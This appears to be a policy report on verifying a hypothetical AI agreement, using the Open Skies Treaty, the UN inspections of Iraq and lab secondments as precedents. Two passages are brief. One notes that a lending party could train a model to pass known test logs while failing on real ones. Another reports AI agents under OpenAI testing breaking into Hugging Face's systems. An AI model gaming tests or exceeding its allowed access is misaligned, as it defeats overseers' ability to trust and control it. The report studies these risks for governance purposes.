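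Each member must accept a yearly quota of flights over its territory and may not fly more missions than its own quota. The quota is 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus combined, and 2 for Portugal. At first, the United States could fly eight missions a year over Russia and Belarus, which could fly four over the United States. By 2018, the treaty had 34 members, and up to 16 of the 42 flights over Russia could be American, according to *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018). By late 2019 the members had flown more than 1,500 missions.

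### One flight, from notice to photographs

Suppose the United States wants to photograph bases in western Russia. The official text, the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), requires the American team to give Russia at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival and to tell all the other members at the same time. Russia must acknowledge the notice within 24 hours. On the flight to Russia, covers that open only from outside the aircraft block the cameras, and Russian officials check the covers on landing.

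Up to ten Russian inspectors then have eight hours to search the aircraft. The annexes, included in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Open Skies Treaty*, allow them to use X-ray and ultrasonic equipment to look for anything the members have not approved. Russia can also ask for a demonstration flight of up to two hours over a ground target to confirm the cameras perform as the Americans claim.

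The American team submits a route, which may cover any point in the country, including military bases. Russia has four hours to accept the route or propose changes. It may propose changes only because of the weather, the state of the airfields or a breach of the route rules. If the two sides cannot agree within eight hours, the Americans may go home without using up one of their flights. If they do agree, the team can take off 24 hours after submitting the route and fly up to 5,000 kilometres from Kubinka, near Moscow. Russian monitors sit at each sensor station and may move around the aircraft and listen to its radio. Nobody may transmit images from the air. The flight must end within 96 hours of the team's scheduled arrival.

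After landing, the two sides seal the film together. If the Americans develop it at home, they must do so within ten days and let two Russian officials into the laboratory. The United States keeps the original negative, and Russia receives a copy made directly from it. Every other member can request a copy, and all of them receive a report on the mission within a week.

### The taxi option

The host can also turn down the visitor's aircraft and supply its own, an arrangement known as the taxi option. This removes the fear that a foreign aircraft carries hidden equipment, but the host could supply poor cameras. The treaty therefore required hosts that used the option after December 2005, when a four-year transition period ended, to provide every permitted type of sensor at the maximum permitted performance, on an aircraft with a range of at least half the planned distance.

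When the host supplies the aircraft, the visitors may inspect the sensors, ask for a demonstration flight and put their own people at the sensor stations. If a sensor does not meet the requirements, they can accept a substitute, wait for a repair, fly anyway or cancel without losing a flight from their quota. The side that does not own the aircraft therefore has to check it, through certification if it is a host admitting a foreign aircraft or authentication if it is a visitor boarding the host's.

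The visiting country usually supplied the aircraft, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2017). Members could also share a flight to save money or use a third country's aircraft, but the treaty did not require any member to lend one. The Federation of American Scientists, in an article-by-article analysis of the treaty, records the US position that the United States might cooperate case by case, on terms that had to stay flexible. A clause that obliged states to lend AI models would go further than Open Skies did.

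### The resolution limit and joint certification

Cameras on treaty flights could have a ground resolution of no better than 30 centimetres, so two objects closer together than that merged in the image. The limit was 50 centimetres for thermal sensors and 3 metres for radar. Companies sell satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimetres, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out, so a host country revealed little that a rival could not buy.

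Inspectors measured a camera's resolution by flying it over rows of black and white bars of decreasing width and finding the narrowest bar they could distinguish in the photograph. Since a camera captures finer detail from lower down, they could then calculate the minimum height at which it stayed within the treaty's 30-centimetre limit. The treaty therefore allowed sharper cameras if they flew high enough. For example, a hypothetical camera that resolves 30 centimetres from 3,000 metres would resolve about 15 centimetres from 1,500 metres, so it could operate only at 3,000 metres or above.

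Sensors also had to be commercially available to all members. Any government could therefore buy the same camera and take it apart, and no state had to allow flights over its territory with a sensor that only its rival understood.

Before anyone could use a new type of aircraft or sensor, the members had the right to certify it together. The owner first gave 60 days' notice and sent technical descriptions and photographs of each sensor. Visiting experts had up to three eight-hour periods to examine the aircraft on the ground, and the owner had to open panels on request. They then observed a test flight over the bars, analysed the results with the owner and wrote a joint report. Members that stayed away could not reject its conclusions, but each member that took part had a veto, because the aircraft stayed out of use until they all agreed.

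### Russia's digital cameras

The treaty originally required cameras to use black-and-white film. The United States supported a change to digital sensors, but funding disputes in Congress delayed the American ones. In 2013, Russia produced the first digital sensor that met the treaty's rules, for its An-30B aircraft, according to The Aviationist's *Analysing U.S. Departure From The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). All 34 members had certified it by June 2014, a US official told TASS, the Russian state news agency (*US certifies Russia’s new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights*). In 2020, the United States still had two aircraft that were decades old, and the Heritage Foundation (2020), a conservative think tank, estimated that replacing them and their sensors would cost about $250 million. The foundation thought Russia's newer equipment might give Russia an advantage.

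The next certification caused a dispute. In September 2018, 72 experts from 23 states examined Russia's new Tu-214ON at Kubinka, TASS reported. The aircraft carried a digital camera that the members had approved two years earlier for two other Russian aircraft. On 11 September, only the American delegation refused to sign the report, and it gave no explanation. The head of Russia's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center said the delegation had cited direct instructions from Washington. A week later, a State Department official told the Senate that the government had needed to consult more technical experts. The United States signed on 24 September, and another official said the review had found the aircraft and sensor fully compliant.

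Nobody outside the US government can tell from this record whether the delay was technical or political. Reif notes that the official did not say what the experts had discussed or why they had not done so earlier. The certification rules set no deadline for resolving a disagreement and did not require a state to give its reasons. The refusal did little damage because it lasted 13 days and Russia had other certified aircraft.

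### Why the United States and Russia left

The more serious disputes concerned where the aircraft could fly. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It also barred flights within 10 kilometres of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. The United States considered both restrictions violations and restricted some Russian flights in response. Georgia refused to accept any quotas that included a Russian flight over its territory. Because the members decided by consensus, they had no quotas for 2018, and regular flights stopped for the year. They did not agree on quotas for 2019 until October 2018.

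President Trump announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russian violations. The withdrawal took effect that November, after the six months' notice the treaty requires. Russia called the accusations "fallacies", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*. Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass images of its territory to the United States, did not get the guarantees it wanted, and left in December 2021. By then the US Air Force had sent both of its Open Skies aircraft to the scrapyard.

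The equipment rules seem to have worked better than the rest of the treaty. The United States and Russia certified each other's instruments for years while they disagreed about access, and the only dispute they settled quickly was over a camera. Both countries still withdrew from the treaty.

### What could carry over to a lent model

Joint examination would be the easiest part of Open Skies to apply to AI. In the running example, American and Chinese experts could test a lent model together and sign a common report. Artificial logs containing planted violations would replace the black and white bars used as targets. Open Skies members could safely give each other diagrams of their targets in advance, because nobody can train a camera to detect the bars but miss tanks. But a lender that knew the test logs could train its model to do well on them and badly on real ones, so each party would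 have to write some of the logs itself and keep them secret until the test.

The test would also need to be much larger, because a model may catch one kind of violation and miss another. A few passes over the bars show how a camera will perform everywhere, because its optics do not depend on what it photographs. If the model finds all 300 planted violations of one kind, the experts can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 of that kind, since a model with a 1 per cent miss rate would find all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time. They would learn little about kinds of violation that nobody thought to plant.

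An approved model is easier to check for changes than an approved aircraft. Up to ten people spent as long as eight hours examining an aircraft, whereas recomputing a hash shows whether anyone has altered a model's weights. The machine that runs the model would still need a physical search.

Selling access to a closed model would satisfy the wording of the rule on common availability but defeat its purpose, because customers can send the model questions but cannot study its weights. A weaker form of the rule could at least give all parties an equal right to test the exact version that inspectors will use, on questions of their own choosing. A stricter rule would limit inspectors to models whose weights every party can examine, which could exclude the strongest models. The parties to Open Skies did not have to make this choice, because an ordinary commercial camera was good enough for the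 treaty's purpose.

Sharing the results is harder. All Open Skies members could receive the same photographs and have their own analysts interpret them, which mattered most to countries without their own satellites. When the regular flights stopped in 2018, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said that the United States could live without the images but that 32 other countries lacked its alternatives. A verification body could share a model's conclusion with every party, along with a signed record of the model and instructions that produced it. But it could not share a laboratory's research logs, so the other parties would not see the evidence behind the conclusion. If they doubted it, they could ask to run a different model on the same logs in the sealed environment.

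The resolution limit has no good equivalent for AI models. Resolution is a single number that both sides can measure and predict from the aircraft's height. A model has many abilities, and a test shows only what it managed under that test's conditions. Better instructions or additional software may later bring out abilities that the experts never measured, so setting a maximum test score would not reliably limit what the model can do. The parties could instead copy the idea behind the minimum height, which is to restrict how an instrument is used rather than how good it is. Limits on the length of a model's answers do this, but they cap the amount of information that leaves the laboratory, not its value. A short answer that identifies a successful training method could be more useful to a competitor than a long list of chip-hours.

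New model versions would make this procedure hard to follow. The 30-centimetre limit dates from 1992, and a member that wanted to replace a sensor had to give 90 days' notice. A lending clause that requires a new model within weeks of a laboratory adopting it would leave no time for such notice. Experts also could not assume that a new version behaves like the last, so they would have to repeat their tests each time. A party that wanted weaker inspections could use its veto to delay every new version.

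The 2018 dispute suggests a partial remedy. Russia could keep using its older certified aircraft while the Tu-214ON awaited certification. Similarly, inspectors could keep using the last approved model until the parties accept its successor. The agreement could also require a party to explain any objection in writing within a week. Open Skies required this of a host that prohibited a flight, but not of a state that refused to certify an aircraft. A determined party could still find a reason to object to each version, leaving inspectors with a model that falls further behind with every release.

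## Borrowed staff, aircraft and intelligence in the UN inspections of Iraq

Unlike Open Skies, the UN inspections of Iraq in the 1990s had an inspectorate, which depended on a handful of governments for much of its staff and equipment. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, as part of the ceasefire terms after the Gulf War. Its job was to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and then to monitor the country to prevent it from rebuilding them. The International Atomic Energy Agency did the same for nuclear weapons. Iraq accepted these terms because it had lost a war, whereas the running example is an agreement between equals. But the case shows in unusual detail what can happen when international inspectors rely on national intelligence services.

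Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat, led UNSCOM until 1997, when Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, succeeded him. From October 1993 their deputy was Charles Duelfer, an American on loan from the State Department. Duelfer (2000), in *Interview with Charles Duelfer*, an oral history for the UN and Yale University, explained how the borrowing worked. His account is often frank, but he was defending an organisation he had helped to run.

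### Inspectors, aircraft and photographs on loan

UNSCOM's first staff had no maps of Iraq. The United States gave them maps and briefings and flew a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, for them. Duelfer understood that the flights cost the United States about $7 million a year. UNSCOM paid nothing for them and gave the crews a UN certificate. Germany provided helicopters and transport aircraft for about three years, until its defence minister decided that Germany had done enough, and Chile then replaced the helicopters. UNSCOM later paid both countries from Iraqi oil revenue. Hatt (2001), a former British member of the commission, writes in *Misunderestimated Arms Control* that UNSCOM had only enough money for its immediate needs and had to ask governments for more on several occasions.

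Many inspectors were secondees, who work for an international body for a fixed term while keeping a post at home. UNSCOM would ask a government either for a named expert or for someone with particular skills, whom the government then chose. Some secondees worked in New York for years or spent months in Iraq as monitors, while others joined a single inspection for a week or two. Duelfer acknowledged that many secondees came from national security establishments, but he saw no alternative because few other employers have experts on ballistic missiles.

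The borrowed staff signed a contract not to take instructions from any government or pass on information without permission. Duelfer had no doubt that many passed on information anyway when they returned home.

The lenders also set conditions on their photographs. UNSCOM had to keep the U-2 images in New York, although the Americans sometimes made them available in Bahrain to train inspectors. Nobody could take them into Iraq. American officials occasionally showed UNSCOM satellite images but did not let it keep any. France later supplied photographs from its Mirage aircraft, and inspectors could take these into Iraq.

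Inspectors prepared for many of their visits at Gateway, an office in Bahrain that the United States ran with Britain, Canada and Australia. It offered maps, cameras and rooms where teams could plan surprise inspections without Iraqi agents listening. UNSCOM did not control the office and gave its chief inspectors no instructions about what to discuss there. Duelfer called this "a murky area" and assumed that the four governments learned something from the conversations.

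### What the help allowed UNSCOM to find

Data from foreign suppliers helped expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. The United States had believed before the war that Iraq had anthrax and botulinum toxin, but UNSCOM concentrated on missiles and chemical weapons and had no full-time biologist until 1994. Its staff then learned from suppliers and from records in Iraq that the country had imported tons of growth medium, which is used to culture bacteria and which hospitals buy by the kilogram. Iraq claimed that uneducated clerks had ordered too much. In July 1995 it admitted to having had an offensive programme. To make its case, UNSCOM needed both the outside data and its own biologists, who could see that Iraq's explanation made no sense.

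Governments also helped inspectors reach people who had left Iraq. In February 1995, after much lobbying, Duelfer got American support for a meeting with Wafiq al-Samarrai, a former head of Iraqi military intelligence. Al-Samarrai gave UNSCOM reason to think that Iraq was hiding work on the nerve agent VX, and described the documents that would prove what Iraq had kept. That August, Hussein Kamal, who had run many of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and the Jordanian government arranged for Ekéus to interview him twice. The Iraqi leadership did not know what Kamal would reveal and handed over a large collection of documents, which Duelfer considered more important than anything Kamal said.

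Israeli experts began meeting UNSCOM's in March 1994 and shared what they knew about how the Iraqi security services were organised. UNSCOM combined this with its own evidence to develop a theory of how those services moved and hid banned material, which it tested from March 1996 in a series of intrusive inspections. During some inspections, the U-2 photographed Iraqi convoys forming up to avoid the teams.

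According to the Security Council review panel's report, attached to *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999), UNSCOM had by 1999 accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and supervised or confirmed the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. Nobody can say how much UNSCOM would have achieved without borrowed help. Its right to go anywhere in Iraq was at least as important as that help, and Duelfer thought that by 1995 it knew more about the country's weapons than any government did, because it had people there. Intelligence also rarely gave UNSCOM proof. If a tip about a warehouse was correct, Iraqi guards would probably block the entrance, and the inspectors could report only that they had been kept out.

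A lender could also delay an inspection by being slow to help. UNSCOM had planned the first of the intrusive inspections for November 1995, but the United States did not deliver the help it had promised. Duelfer urged Ekéus to cancel the inspection as a message to Washington. The help then came, and the inspection took place four months late. UNSCOM had some leverage because the United States wanted the inspections to happen, and it would have had less if it had been inspecting the United States.

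### The eavesdropping reports of 1999

Iraq had complained since 1991 that an American reconnaissance aircraft could be a cover for spying. In October 1997 it refused U-2 flights and American inspectors, and UNSCOM withdrew its staff for a time. Russia then proposed, unsuccessfully, that UNSCOM replace its single American deputy with five deputies, one from each permanent member of the Security Council. In August 1998 Iraq restricted the inspectors to sites they already visited. Scott Ritter, an American inspector, resigned that month in protest at what he saw as weak support for inspections, and later spoke publicly about the Israeli help. The last inspectors left on 16 December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq.

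Three weeks later, two American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections for its own purposes. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), in the Boston Globe, reported that agents working under UN cover had eavesdropped on the units guarding Saddam Hussein and tracked his movements. The Washington Post reported that the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped American intelligence. Annan's spokesman denied this the same day, saying that Annan had only rumours and that Butler had categorically denied the allegations when Annan asked him (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence*, 1999). Butler told reporters that UNSCOM had "never conducted spying for anybody" (press report archived by the Global Policy Forum).

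US officials soon confirmed part of the story. An eavesdropping operation, code-named Shake the Tree, had used commercial scanners to pick up radio messages between Iraqi units that were hiding material from inspectors. UNSCOM's leaders knew about it. According to a press report from that January, archived by CASI, a British group that campaigned against the sanctions on Iraq, the officials said they had given Butler and his deputy whatever was relevant to the inspections. The United States kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise Saddam Hussein's government, although the officials said this material had been of little use. Until then they had denied using such intelligence for American purposes.

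A more serious allegation followed on 2 March, when Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that American agents had hidden a second listening system inside UNSCOM's equipment. UNSCOM used video cameras to watch distant factories and research sites, and at first its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built and maintained the stations were intelligence operatives, who had hidden antennas in some stations to intercept microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their forces in the field. These messages were useful to American military planners but had little to do with banned weapons.

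Gellman relied on classified documents and US government employees who would not give their names. The employees told him that UNSCOM neither approved the system nor received anything from it. One official said American agencies wanted their own access to Iraqi communications because an international body might not keep operating as before. Officials had considered the danger of discrediting arms control, but thought discovery unlikely and the stakes in Iraq high enough to justify the risk.

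The US government did not confirm this second operation in its replies to the Post, but its spokesmen declined to repeat an earlier denial that it had placed agents on UN teams. James Rubin of the State Department would neither confirm nor deny the report, and argued that Iraq was a unique case that set no precedent for other inspections. Ekéus did not believe the report, because the relay stations stood in the open and Iraqi technicians regularly took them apart. Butler's spokesman said he knew nothing about it. Gellman was told that Butler had said in private that if the story was true, he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers". Gellman's sources also claimed that the CIA had informed Duelfer so that UNSCOM's staff would not interfere. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls.

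Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* also distinguished between the two operations. The US government had confirmed the one that UNSCOM knew about but would not discuss the other, which Annan, Butler and Ekéus all said they knew nothing about. Even the confirmed operation caused trouble for UNSCOM, because it showed that Washington had kept intelligence gathered through a UN inspection for its own use. Russia had already demanded Butler's resignation and a UN investigation in January, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

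### The review panel and Resolution 1284

The Security Council asked a panel led by Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, how to restart inspections. According to Arms Control Today, 11 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and three from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the inspectorates under review. Duelfer was on the panel. The panel did not investigate the spying allegations, but several of its recommendations would have made such spying harder.

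The panel proposed that the UN employ more of the inspectors directly and limit its use of staff whom governments lent without charge. It recommended that the inspectorate buy its own monitoring technology, do more of its own laboratory analysis and have secure, independent funding. It wanted the inspectorate to keep using aerial and satellite images, but to be able to draw its own conclusions from them. The panel also said that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors, and that nobody should use the monitoring system for purposes outside the Council's resolutions. It accepted that inspectors might still have to clarify intelligence by talking to the governments that supplied it.

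In December 1999 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Eleven members voted for the resolution and none against, but Russia, China, France and Malaysia abstained (Disarmament Diplomacy, *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution*, 1999). The resolution made UNMOVIC's staff international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government. The UN's plan for UNMOVIC also called for recruiting staff from the broadest possible range of countries.

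Some supporters of inspections thought this went too far. A Washington Institute report by de Messieres contains the complaint that the new arrangements might keep experienced arms control specialists out of UNMOVIC to placate Iraq.

Duelfer and Hatt disagree about whether UN employment makes staff more loyal. Hatt recommends that the inspectorate pay its own people, because intelligence analysts in particular will keep their links with the agencies they came from. Duelfer, interviewed the year before, pointed out that a secondee who leaks can be sent home within two days, whereas a UN employee can appeal, and the evidence may come from a source who cannot be named. He also knew of UN employees who had sold information to Iraq. When Ekéus met Hussein Kamal in Jordan, Kamal learned that the UNSCOM interpreter was Syrian and demanded that he leave, because Iraq had been paying a Syrian interpreter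 at UNSCOM. Duelfer was not sure that this interpreter was the one Iraq had paid, but said investigators later confirmed another case beyond doubt.

The two men mostly worry about different dangers. A UN salary gives the lender less power over an inspector's career, but does nothing to stop the host from bribing him. An inspectorate could combine their proposals by paying everyone itself and hiring on short contracts that it can end quickly. It would then have to prevent governments from using those contracts to get rid of an inspector they disliked.

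### UNMOVIC's inspections of 2002 and 2003

UNMOVIC began inspections in Iraq on 27 November 2002. Its head, Hans Blix, admitted that he could not rule out spies on his team and said he would order any he found to leave, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy. A month earlier, the Security Council had been discussing a proposal about the inspections. One former inspector thought it would let American experts on the UN team handle US intelligence and send what they gathered straight to Washington. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that the aim was to keep secrets from Iraqi informants. A Council diplomat denied that the proposal's wording would give cover to intelligence agents. Resolution 1441, which the Council passed in November, left the choice of inspectors to UNMOVIC and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

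UNMOVIC still had to borrow aircraft and intelligence. Resolution 1441 asked governments to suggest sites to inspect and people to interview, and Blix said he would take their information without trading anything for it. Iraq at first refused to guarantee the safety of American U-2 flights but relented in February 2003, and the flights began that month. French Mirage aircraft followed, and Germany and Russia offered aircraft too. UNMOVIC could also buy commercial satellite images, which let it check some of what governments told it.

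These inspections were a fairly good test of the inspectors' independence. On 14 February 2003 Blix publicly questioned part of the American case for war. US Secretary of State Colin Powell had shown the Council satellite images that he said revealed Iraq clearing a chemical weapons site before an inspection, but Blix said the movements could just as easily have been routine. The United States did not withdraw the U-2 in response. Three weeks later, the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Council that documents governments had given it about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic.

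UNMOVIC also concluded that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometres, and it supervised the destruction of about 70 of the missiles. It found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but would not declare that there were none, because Iraq had not explained what had happened to some of its old material. The inspectors left on 18 March 2003, just before the American-led invasion. In 2004 an American search team, by then under Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had had no such stocks.

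The contrast with UNSCOM does not prove that the new staffing rules worked, because UNMOVIC's inspections lasted less than four months, Iraq cooperated while a large American army gathered on its border, and the inspectors benefited from what UNSCOM had learned. But their record shows that an inspectorate can use a government's aircraft and still contradict that government in public, at least when the government has other reasons to keep the flights going.

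### Which damage came from borrowing, and which from missing rules

Borrowing gave Iraq an argument that other governments could take seriously, and UNSCOM had no authority in Iraq without their support. Hatt, whose government was one of UNSCOM's strongest backers, called the eavesdropping allegations "a great destroyer of international confidence". But Iraq was hiding weapons programmes from the start, years before the reported eavesdropping, so borrowing was not its motive for obstructing inspections. The newspaper reports of 1999 cannot have ended the inspections either, because the inspectors had already left. The Arms Control Association gives other reasons why China, France and Russia had become less willing to enforce inspections, including constant confrontations, the suffering that sanctions caused and the trade these countries were losing.

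Some of the damage would have been hard to avoid in any arrangement that depended so heavily on one lender. An American deputy, American aircraft and an American-led office in Bahrain made UNSCOM look partial even when its findings were correct. The lender could delay an inspection or end a loan. A lender also learned something whenever UNSCOM asked it for advice. As Duelfer pointed out, Russian specialists could not assess an Iraqi engine without seeing it. Similarly, inspectors who borrowed an AI model that ran on its owner's servers would have to send a laboratory's logs to those servers to have the model assess them.

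Better rules could have reduced the damage from Shake the Tree and Gateway. UNSCOM had a legitimate reason to listen to the units that were hiding weapons from it, and Duelfer saw no difference in principle between this and photographing their convoys from the air. But the United States could keep whatever else it heard. A written agreement could have reserved the recordings for UNSCOM and required that anything unrelated to weapons be destroyed, and instructions to chief inspectors could have limited what they discussed in Bahrain. UNSCOM would still have struggled to check what American analysts did with recordings they held. In the running example, inspectors would not have to rely on a promise if the lent model ran in a sealed machine that released only a verdict.

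The hidden antennas, if Gellman's sources were right, are a different problem because UNSCOM had not authorised them. Its contracts already forbade staff to take outside instructions, so another prohibition would probably have changed little. UNSCOM needed its own engineers who could take a relay station apart and recognise a component that did not belong there, but the people who maintained the stations worked for the lender. Gellman reports that UNSCOM's director of operations, a US Air Force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the system's American designer over how little the designer disclosed, and that Washington eventually recalled the colonel. Some of UNSCOM's technicians noticed unexplained bursts of radio transmission when the U-2 passed overhead, but they could not find the source.

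## Rotating laboratory staff through the inspectorate

An AI verification body would need people who can spot problems in training code and experiment logs, and many of the best qualified work for the companies it would inspect. It could take them on secondment, as UNSCOM did with weapons experts from governments.

### Knowledge without a model

A secondee from a frontier laboratory would know how laboratories build and test models today, and therefore how one could misreport its work. Suppose the laboratory in the running example claims that people direct most of its experiments, and its records include a human approval for each one. A secondee who has used similar tools might explain that one click can approve hundreds of runs designed by an AI agent, and that inspectors should also ask for the agent's transcripts, which someone who left the field a few years ago might not know to do.

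The secondee would not bring the model, because the weights stay with the laboratory unless it also agrees to lend them. A recent investigation suggests that expert staff are no substitute for the model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers investigated, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from another non-profit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

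A verification body staffed by secondees would therefore still need a model to do most of the reading, though the secondees could choose the questions and catch some of the bad answers. Such a model is hard to get independently. METR, for example, runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they bill for model use.

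### Who inspects under existing treaties

In April 2026, Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre invited arms control specialists and students to study its database of treaties for lessons about AI. The database covers 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance, from treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts who does the inspecting. In bilateral treaties, the two states inspect each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms (95 per cent). In multilateral treaties, states inspect each other under 53 per cent of the mechanisms, a body created by the treaty inspects under 26 per cent, and an existing outside body inspects under 21 per cent.

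*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by a second team from the same event (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), describes what mutual inspection can involve. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both groups worked openly for their own governments, so nobody had to believe they were neutral. Someone seconded from a lab to an international body would have to be neutral while expecting to return to a company with an interest in the findings.

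The running example starts as an agreement between two countries, so the closest precedents are treaties without an international inspectorate. The counts record what states agreed to, but not how well it worked. The 99 mechanisms also come from only about thirty treaties, and provisions of the same treaty tend to resemble each other, so the counts are less informative than 99 independent cases would be.

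Andersson Sundén and colleagues think the number of parties explains much of the pattern. Two states can organise mutual inspections, but a large group would need hundreds of them. Governments also find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. They recommend a new inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty, modelled partly on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and leave its staffing to later work. Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee laboratories, while preparing for an international body.

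The database gives some support for an international body in the hardest cases. Institutions carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, although they run only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. A challenge inspection usually follows an accusation, when the accused state has most reason to reject inspectors from the accuser. But the right to demand an inspection is of little use if governments are afraid to exercise it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that states have tended not to request challenge inspections of a country that a great power protects. They want unusual patterns of computation to trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation.

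### Pay and length of service

Inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, by the same team's figures, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The team gives no source for either range. Even if both are rough, an engineer who joined an inspectorate could lose about three-quarters of their income or more. Arms control bodies have usually recruited from fields with few private employers, so they have little experience competing with such salaries.

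Secondment would avoid the pay cut because the laboratory could keep paying the secondee's salary. At the rates above, 60 secondees would cost $30 million to $180 million a year, compared with $4.8 million to $7.8 million for 60 ordinary inspectors. But a verification body that accepted this help would depend on the companies it inspects, and those companies would decide its staff's bonuses and promotions. The treaty parties could instead collect a levy from all the laboratories and pay every secondee from a common fund. This would stop a laboratory from using a secondee's salary as leverage, but the laboratory would still control the job the secondee returns to.

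The existing rules for international civil servants address outside instructions, which are a narrower problem than career incentives. Article 100 of the UN Charter, which bound UNMOVIC's staff, prohibits them from taking instructions from companies as well as governments. But a secondee who wants a good job afterwards can tell which findings their employer would dislike without being instructed.

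Short terms also waste experience. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that the OPCW's seven-year limit on service already drives experts away, though they do not say how many, and they advise an AI inspectorate to learn from this. An inspectorate of 60 would lose fewer than nine people in a typical year if everyone served seven years, but 40 if everyone were on an 18-month secondment. However, they also estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so an inspector who spent seven years away from a laboratory could fall several cycles behind.

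### The chair of ARIA and the limits of recusal

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, in which a person takes no part in decisions that affect their other employer. A British case from September 2026 shows that people may reject this remedy even when officials have approved it. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research with public money. He joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs and planned to keep his ARIA post.

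According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, a government department had reviewed the plan and agreed safeguards with ARIA, under which Clifford would step back from any ARIA business that could create a conflict. ARIA already had a commercial licence with Anthropic, but the company said he took no part in those discussions and had no access to them. ARIA's executives handled them with outside lawyers.

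On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science, innovation and technology committee, wrote to the minister for AI that the two roles created "a clear conflict of interest". Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), asked what would prevent anyone from sharing commercially valuable information, intentionally or not. She also asked whether the government could imagine a conflict serious enough to require a change of role rather than recusal.

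Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA five days after joining Anthropic. He said he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work, but the Guardian reported that MPs had forced him out. At the government's request, he agreed to stay until 6 November, again with safeguards. The Next Web notes that nobody accused him of doing anything improper.

ARIA funds research and does not inspect AI companies, so the comparison with a secondee is loose. There was also no time to see whether the safeguards worked, and the dispute was about whether outsiders would trust them. An AI inspectorate would have to persuade a more sceptical audience, because its findings could restrict the secondee's employer and a rival government would read them.

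### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside organisations can also send people into a laboratory. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". If a verification body embedded its permanent inspectors in the same way, they could learn a laboratory's current practice without working for it. Both programmes are voluntary and the companies choose their evaluators, so they are better evidence of what laboratories will accept than of what a treaty could require.

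Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had begun to give METR this kind of access. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risk, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less favourable terms; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, for example, needs approval to publish.

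Anthropic also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. But the first embedded evaluator it named was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay it directly for the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against embedding anyone who does other significant business with the laboratory.

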